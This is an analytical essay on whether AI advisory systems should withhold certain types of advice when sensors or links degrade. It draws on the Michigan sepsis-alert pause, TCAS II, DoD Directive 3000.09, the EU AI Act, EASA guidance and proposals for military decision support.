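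In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared the volume of alerts in the week three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the volume in the week three weeks after it. They report that Michigan paused the alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, when nurses complained that there were too many.

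| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had cancelled planned surgery and that the remaining patients were sicker on average. As a rough check using their figures, if none of the departing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have amounted to 14% of the remaining patients. The further rise to 21% requires either sicker patients or a model that had become less accurate. The study did not test accuracy, so it cannot show which. It therefore supports the nurses' complaint about the number of alerts but not the letter's claim that they were spurious.

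The hospital may have acted late. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert had already reached 15% two weeks after the first case, so monitoring the alert rate might have prompted a review sooner than the nurses' complaints did. Someone would still have had to compare a sample of the additional alerts with the patients' diagnoses to find out whether they were wrong.

Switching everything off also removes any correct alerts. Neither account reports how many cases of sepsis staff recognised later as a result, but the loss may have been small. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later test in which the model did no better than chance on data from before patients received treatment or medical tests. If the model mostly identified patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis, doctors would have lost little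 early warning when it was switched off.

The model gives each patient a risk score and issues an alert when the score passes a threshold. The hospital could have considered stopping the alerts but leaving the scores available. This would have spared nurses the interruptions, but it would not have made the scores more accurate, because a fever distorts both. It is unclear whether Michigan did something like this. Finlayson and colleagues write that the hospital deactivated the model, while Wong and colleagues write that it paused the alerts. Neither account specifies whether clinicians could still see the scores.

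The hospital could instead have withheld alerts only for patients with known or suspected COVID-19. If it could identify those patients quickly, this would have kept alerts for patients whose fevers still indicated the same things as before. But it would also have needed evidence that the model still worked for these other patients, which a busy hospital may not have had time to collect. Turning off all alerts was less selective but required less evidence.

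After withdrawing a model's alerts, a hospital could keep running the model silently, so that staff can check its output without clinicians seeing it, and restore the alerts when the results are good enough. Because nobody would act on the hidden alerts, staff could judge the predictions without having to account for their effect on treatment. Finlayson and colleagues suggest running a model silently in this way before introducing it in a new setting.

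### Which errors reach the files

Incident files contain events that somebody noticed, and some results of a restriction are much easier to notice than others.

| What happens | What usually remains on record |
|---|---|
| The system gives wrong advice and the user follows it | The advice, the action and any harm |
| The system gives wrong advice and the user rejects it | A report, if the user files one |
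| The system withholds needed advice and serious harm follows | An accident investigation |
| The system withholds needed advice and the user copes or is lucky | Often nothing |
| The system withholds wrong advice | Often nothing |

Wrong advice that reaches the user is easier to find than missing advice. A crew that receives an instruction at 100 feet has something specific to report. If a faulty altimeter had instead suppressed all resolution advisories for ten minutes with no other aircraft nearby, the crew might never have known. Reporting rules can increase this difference. Section 830.5 of the NTSB's regulations requires operators to report certain resolution advisories, but that requirement doesn't cover an advisory that never appeared.

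Investigators record missing advice mainly when the result is terrible. In testimony to Congress about the Washington collision, the NTSB (2026) said its reasons for investigating some transport accidents include catastrophic outcomes and recurring problems. These criteria are sensible given limited staff, but they make investigated accidents a poor sample of all the times a restriction applied.

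Suppose a restriction stops 100 wrong instructions that users would have followed and 10 right ones that they needed, and one of those 10 cases ends in an accident. The incident reports will then contain one case against the restriction and none in its favour, even if most of the wrong instructions would have caused harm. The reports alone therefore provide almost none of the figures needed to estimate the break-even rate of false restrictions.

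The hospital case has a similar gap. A rush of alerts annoys many nurses at once, and the computer records how many there were. But if staff recognise one patient's sepsis two hours late because no alert appeared, the delay looks like an ordinary diagnostic difficulty. The Michigan case was also published partly because someone involved in the decision helped write about it. Hospitals that kept similar alerts running, or switched them off without publishing anything, are harder to find.

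FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference* cites a fatal accident in New Mexico in May 2026, when a King Air C90 crashed on approach while the US military was jamming satellite navigation in the area. The NTSB's preliminary report confirms the jamming but does not establish whether it contributed to the crash. Until investigators establish that, the accident can't count as an example of either error.

Routine data can correct some of this bias because they include flights that nobody reported. The NTSB found that several data sources showed the risk of a midair collision near Washington before the accident. It recommended a process for promptly notifying those involved after near midair collisions or traffic advisories. TCAS II still gives traffic advisories below 900 feet, so records of them could show where the height limit most often leaves crews without an instruction.

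An AI advisor could keep a more direct record. The restriction leaves its model unchanged, so the system can log the instruction it would have given, and engineers can later check whether that instruction was right. The log would include cases that never become incidents, but engineers would still have to estimate how the user would have responded to the instruction.

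## Official rules and expert proposals: narrow the advice or move the authority

Aviation standards specify the heights at which TCAS II stops giving each instruction, but general rules for AI are less specific. When conditions worsen, officials and experts recommend one or more of four responses: give less advice, have people check more, stop the system, or let it act alone. At the reactor, these would mean withholding valve instructions, having a second operator confirm each one, switching the advisor off, or letting it turn the valve.

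The main US and EU texts rely mostly on human review and on stopping the system. None requires a system to withhold some types of recommendation while still giving others, though all allow it. These texts show what officials require and experts recommend, but not what leads to better decisions.

### Weapons that lose contact with their operators

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected, and an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets by itself once activated. The 2012 text required designers to ensure that if a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform lost some or all of its communications, it "does not autonomously select and engage" targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

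Suppose an operator assigns an armed drone one vehicle as a target, and the link then fails. The drone may still attack that vehicle, but not another it detects later. The operator keeps the authority to choose targets but cannot update the choice. If civilians then gather around the vehicle, the operator can't call off the attack, and the 2012 sentence set no time limit on it. The sentence also restricted only the weapon's actions and did not cover any advice it gives.

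The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the version that took effect in January 2023, no longer contains that sentence. It requires weapons to complete an engagement within a time frame, an area and other limits consistent with the operator's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. A weapon without a link to the operator may continue if it stays within these limits, but otherwise it must end the engagement.

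Dropping the sentence probably changed less than it seems. A drone designed to choose its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode, so with some exceptions it needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The department also requires designers to minimise failures, including those caused by degraded communications, jamming and spoofing. It adds that minimising failures does not mean never engaging targets, acknowledging that holding back also has drawbacks.

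Neither version requires restricting recommendations by type. The 2023 directive permits it, since it requires operators to have clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. But such a design would need a lot of testing under the directive, because each new operating state needs its own tests, and changes to how a system moves between states may require retesting the whole system. A weapon with three sets of permitted advice, as in the reactor's table, would have three such states and six possible transitions between them.

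The directive covers advice only when it is part of a weapon system, such as a function that points out possible targets to the operator. It does not cover separate software that ranks targets for headquarters staff. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, consider this a serious gap and want the directive to cover such software. They would make a named person accountable for each engagement and have operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the process. These measures would add human review without restricting the advice. If a system proposed 100 targets a day and each took ten minutes to review at each of four stages, review would take about 67 staff hours a day.

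The directive is also under revision, so any of these provisions could change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days of 5 June (by 3 September) and a yearly review after that. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the department how it would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Congress was also considering its own instructions. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the House bill was less specific than the Senate's and left more to the Pentagon.

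### Oversight and robustness in the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. Article 14 requires civilian systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that prioritises emergency patients, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output", decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and bring it to a safe stop.

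Article 14 therefore leaves it to the person to filter the advice. A hospital could meet these requirements with a system that keeps showing every kind of advice after its data go bad, provided that staff can recognise the problem and reject the advice. Under the offer-or-withhold rule, this works if staff can tell right advice from wrong well enough under that fault. Article 14 does not prescribe a way to measure that ability.

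Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, both within the system and in its surroundings. Providers may achieve this with technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The Act's introductory text gives one example, a mechanism that safely interrupts operation when the system leaves predetermined boundaries. Such a mechanism is closer to shutting the advisor off than to restricting its advice.

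Neither article requires a system to restrict its advice by type, but both permit it. Article 14 requires oversight measures that match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use. A provider could argue that withholding valve instructions is one such measure. Withholding them without notice would be harder to defend, because overseers could not tell which advice the system had stopped giving. Article 15 requires providers to state accuracy levels in the instructions for use. A provider could state them separately for each type of advice and each operating condition, which would give users a basis for trusting one type more than another.

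These duties do not apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 piece in The National Law Review, an amendment postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Until then, there can be no record of how well the Act's two articles work in practice.

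### Inside or outside the intended operating conditions

EASA's aviation guidance goes further on detecting changes in conditions. In the 2024 issue, which covers Level 1 and 2 systems, EASA expects applicants to define the conditions under which a machine-learning component performs as promised. The system should then monitor whether the range and distribution of its inputs stay within those boundaries, and warn the end user when they do not. EASA also expects training to cover how users should respond to these warnings.

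The reactor example shows why both checks matter. A coolant flow at half its usual level may be normal during start-up, and a valve at 40 percent with normal pump power is routine, so each value passes a range check. But if these values never appeared together in the training data, a distribution check can flag the combination, although it cannot show whether the flow or the meter is at fault.

EASA's guidance therefore calls for a condition monitor and a message to the user, but it does not require the system to withhold any type of advice. If other measures leave too much risk, one option it describes is to deactivate the AI and switch to a conventional backup. Restriction by type could still result indirectly if separate components produced diagnoses and valve instructions, because each would have its own boundaries and the system could stop one and keep the other. If a single language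 model produced both, the monitor would give a single warning covering both. Under the proposed extension to Level 3, there may be nobody present to receive a warning.

The White House memorandum instead defines robustness as the ability to maintain "a level of performance", including outside intended operating conditions. The definition does not specify which kind of performance matters, so an engineer could read it as requiring the system to keep giving every kind of advice, or could argue that dropping unreliable advice maintains the quality of the rest.

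### Requirements that nobody has checked

Officials may not know whether their systems meet such requirements. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a US Government Accountability Office survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, although the department's guidelines encourage it. Ten projects, some at an early stage, are too few to estimate how common this is. A permitted set needs such monitoring because the accuracy figures it is based on can become outdated.

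In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and considered how well they suit AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps and use tools. They conclude that test results can satisfy process requirements without justifying claims about how a system will behave in the field. For example, an agent may choose its own sources of information and add to its memory from one week to the next.

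This makes it even harder to tell which types of advice a failed sensor makes unreliable, because an agent may use different inputs each time. Richard and colleagues think that if testing methods mature, narrower claims can still be justified, such as claims about a bounded mission or about constraints that the software enforces while running. They also recommend expiry conditions for evidence, which would have a similar effect to Chang's rule that each new version of a predictor must qualify again.

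### Adjusting settings, people or architecture

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recommends that commanders decide when, where and in what context their forces may use a decision-support system. It also recommends that forces be ready to "adapt software settings as conditions and risk tolerance change." Those settings could include the types of advice the system gives, so the recommendation permits restricting that advice but doesn't specify a restriction.

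Conditions and risk tolerance call for different adjustments. A failed sensor changes how often the advice is right. A commander with a higher risk tolerance will accept a worse outcome for a chance of success. That may justify a bold plan, but it does not improve bad advice. If mistakes by the system and the commander are equally harmful, the system should still withhold advice that is right less often than the commander alone. CSET itself warns that overreliance can lead to poor decisions in extreme situations, when risk tolerance is high.

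CSET also distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people, for which accurate models are lacking. A designer could use this distinction to separate two kinds of recommendation that look alike on a screen. If intelligence on the enemy's intentions is a week old, a system might still estimate how far an enemy convoy can travel on its fuel, which is mostly a physical question, but withhold its forecast of whether the convoy will retreat.

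Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, propose adjusting the system's autonomy instead. They want deeper human involvement when risk is high, but would allow more autonomy, with safeguards, when time is short. These rules conflict when an object that could be a missile or an airliner approaches a warship at high speed. A person should check because the risk is high, but there may be only 30 seconds. The paper recommends mandatory human checkpoints at defined thresholds, which suggests that risk should take priority, but it does not settle the conflict. Degraded sensors increase the chance of this conflict because mistakes become more likely while the time available stays the same.

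More human involvement also helps only if the officer can get information the system lacks, for example by seeing the object or radioing the airliner. An officer who sees only the same faulty radar track may just delay the same mistake.

Some military planners already favour autonomy for its speed. The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envisage systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions, so the change is a plan for the future rather than a description of current practice.

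Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, treat human authority as a property of the system's architecture. They argue that having a person somewhere in the process is not enough to preserve it. People must be able to reject an output without disrupting the work, and to see which model, data and rules produced it. Ambiguous or high-stakes cases must go to a higher level of review, and no output may directly trigger a consequential action.

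In Wei and Shu's design, AI models produce analysis, and a separate layer controlled by the state determines whether each output is admissible. The state would also decide which kinds of output may inform which operational actions. Of the expert proposals, this is the closest to a permitted set, and it could include restrictions that depend on operating conditions. Wei and Shu also want a fallback for when a model is unavailable or not certified for a given context, because a system that stops may be safe but leaves its users without support.

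Wei and Shu mainly worry that a commercial supplier could restrict a model in ways the military does not want. The White House memorandum addresses the same risk by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system that personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The user's organisation would therefore have to own any restriction on advisory outputs, or at least consent to it. Wei and Shu describe their argument as conceptual, and they keep the internal methods of their design secret, so outsiders can't test whether its control layer would withhold the right outputs.

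### When the link to the human fails

The best argument for moving authority to the machine is that a remote machine that has lost all contact with its operator cannot deliver any advice, so restricting its advice makes no difference. An article in War on the Rocks makes the military case, calling autonomous weapons increasingly critical as US forces prepare to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications.

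But "lost communications" can refer to several different failures, and restriction is useless in only one of them.

| What fails | Does advice reach a person? | What a restriction can do |
|---|---|---|
| Link between a remote machine and its operator | No | Nothing until the link returns |
| Link between the advisor and a distant sensor | Yes | Withhold the advice that needs that sensor |
| Part of the link's capacity | Yes, but late or incomplete | Withhold instructions that would arrive too late, and keep dated reports |
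| Link between a commander and distant units | Yes | Withhold plans that depend on new orders getting through |

When a link slows, a recommendation may still reach the operator without the evidence for it, because "Target confirmed" takes a few bytes while the image supporting it may take several million. The operator can then only accept or reject the recommendation blindly. A designer could have the system withhold a recommendation until its evidence arrives.

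Even when the link fails completely, it doesn't follow that the machine should decide. It could also carry out a preset default, such as stopping or returning to base, or wait for the link to return. Suppose the link returns in time with probability *q*. The human is then right with probability *h*, and otherwise the machine carries out a default that is right with probability *d*. Waiting leads to the right action with probability

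*q*·*h* + (1 − *q*)·*d*

The machine should act on its own only if its probability of being right, *m*, is higher than the probability that waiting is right. In an invented example, a crewless survey boat loses contact with the shore while another vessel approaches. The boat can act on its own choice, which is right 75% of the time, or wait for the remote operator, who would be right 90% of the time. If it waits and the link doesn't return in time, it stops, which is right 70% of the time. If the link returns in time in half of such cases, waiting is right 80% of the time, so the boat should wait. It should act on its own only if the link returns in time in fewer than a quarter of cases.

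If the link returns in only 10% of cases, waiting is right 72% of the time, so acting has a small advantage. That advantage disappears if a wrong manoeuvre by the boat does more than 1.12 times as much harm as other mistakes. The comparison also depends on *m* staying at 75% when the link fails, but jamming that cuts the link may disrupt the boat's satellite navigation too, making its choices less reliable. If losing the link gives the machine more authority, an adversary with a jammer can decide when that happens.

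People can keep some authority by making decisions in advance. The article in War on the Rocks stresses the human judgement involved in authorising force before a weapon is deployed. The 2012 directive allowed a narrow form of advance decision, where the operator chose the particular target. An autonomous weapon allows a broader form, where people approve the mission and its limits, and the machine selects targets within them. In both cases people decide with older information than a working link would have given them. The lost-link argument shows that such decisions have to come earlier, but not how much they should leave to the machine.

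### Options that the commander never sees

Critics of military decision support object that a commander can keep formal authority and still lose much of the choice. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that these systems structure the decision before the human enters it. Annett and Giordano write that early systems for intelligence and surveillance have already narrowed the options people perceive before any human review. A short note from the Royal Australian Air Force warns that AI can "quietly shrink command choice". On this view, restricting a system's advice adds another filter, which the commander may not know about.

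How far the objection applies depends on what the system withholds. Suppose a planning system considers twelve courses of action and shows the best three. If old satellite images make its rankings unreliable, it could withdraw the whole list and show only a map with the age of each report. The commander would then have to work out the options with less influence from the machine. If it instead removed only the two options that relied on the old images, it would push the commander towards the third. Withholding an entire type of recommendation is therefore less likely to steer the choice than deleting single items.

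The usual reply to the objection is that the system should disclose what it withholds. A message such as "two air options withheld, images nine hours old" lets the commander know that the remaining option was not fairly compared with the others. The commander can then order new images or ask the staff to develop an air option themselves. The message should probably not describe the withheld options in detail, because a commander who reads the details has in effect received the advice.

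Disclosure limits the problem but does not remove it. The system can report only the options it generated and then withheld, not a plan that it never considered. Disclosure also doesn't address ordinary ranking, which hides nine of the twelve options even when all the data are good. The commander also has to notice the message, and trained professionals can miss this kind of information, as airline pilots did when they overlooked changes in their autopilot's mode labels. Finally, relying on disclosure assumes that a commander who knows options are missing will look for them. That assumption is reasonable, but no experiment on withholding military advice supports it so far.
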